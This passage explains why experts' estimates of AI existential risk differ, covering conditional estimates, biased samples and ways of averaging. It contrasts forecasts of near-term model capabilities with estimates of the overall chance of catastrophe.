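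Some of the figures also depend on a condition. For example, someone might think that unimpeded AI development has a 70% chance of ending in disaster, that there is only a 25% chance development will be unimpeded, and that there is no danger otherwise. Their overall estimate would be 17.5%. Someone else could give the same estimate because they think disaster is unlikely even if nobody slows AI down. The two would probably disagree about whether governments should intervene.

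The people in the table are also not a random sample. An audience for a book with that title may already have been worried, and nobody asked the people who didn't attend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

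Even when everyone answers the same question, the combined estimate depends on the kind of average. In the 2023 debate, the final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is about 1.5%.

### What experts can estimate so far

The best evidence on experts' estimates covers near-term capabilities and single steps toward a catastrophe. Experts have often estimated these badly, but others could find the errors within months or a few years, measure their size and ask for new forecasts. The developer in the running example could likewise forecast when its next model will complete a simulated network attack, and compare how well novices carry out parts of such an attack with and without the model. Insurers could price the damage from particular attacks.

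Experts have not been able to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe in this sense. Long debates barely reduced their disagreement, and good records on short-range forecasts have not made clear whose view to trust. The developer would have the same difficulty combining its results. It would still need to know how often sufficient help leads to a billion-dollar attack, and specialists who accepted every measurement could still disagree about that by a factor of a thousand.
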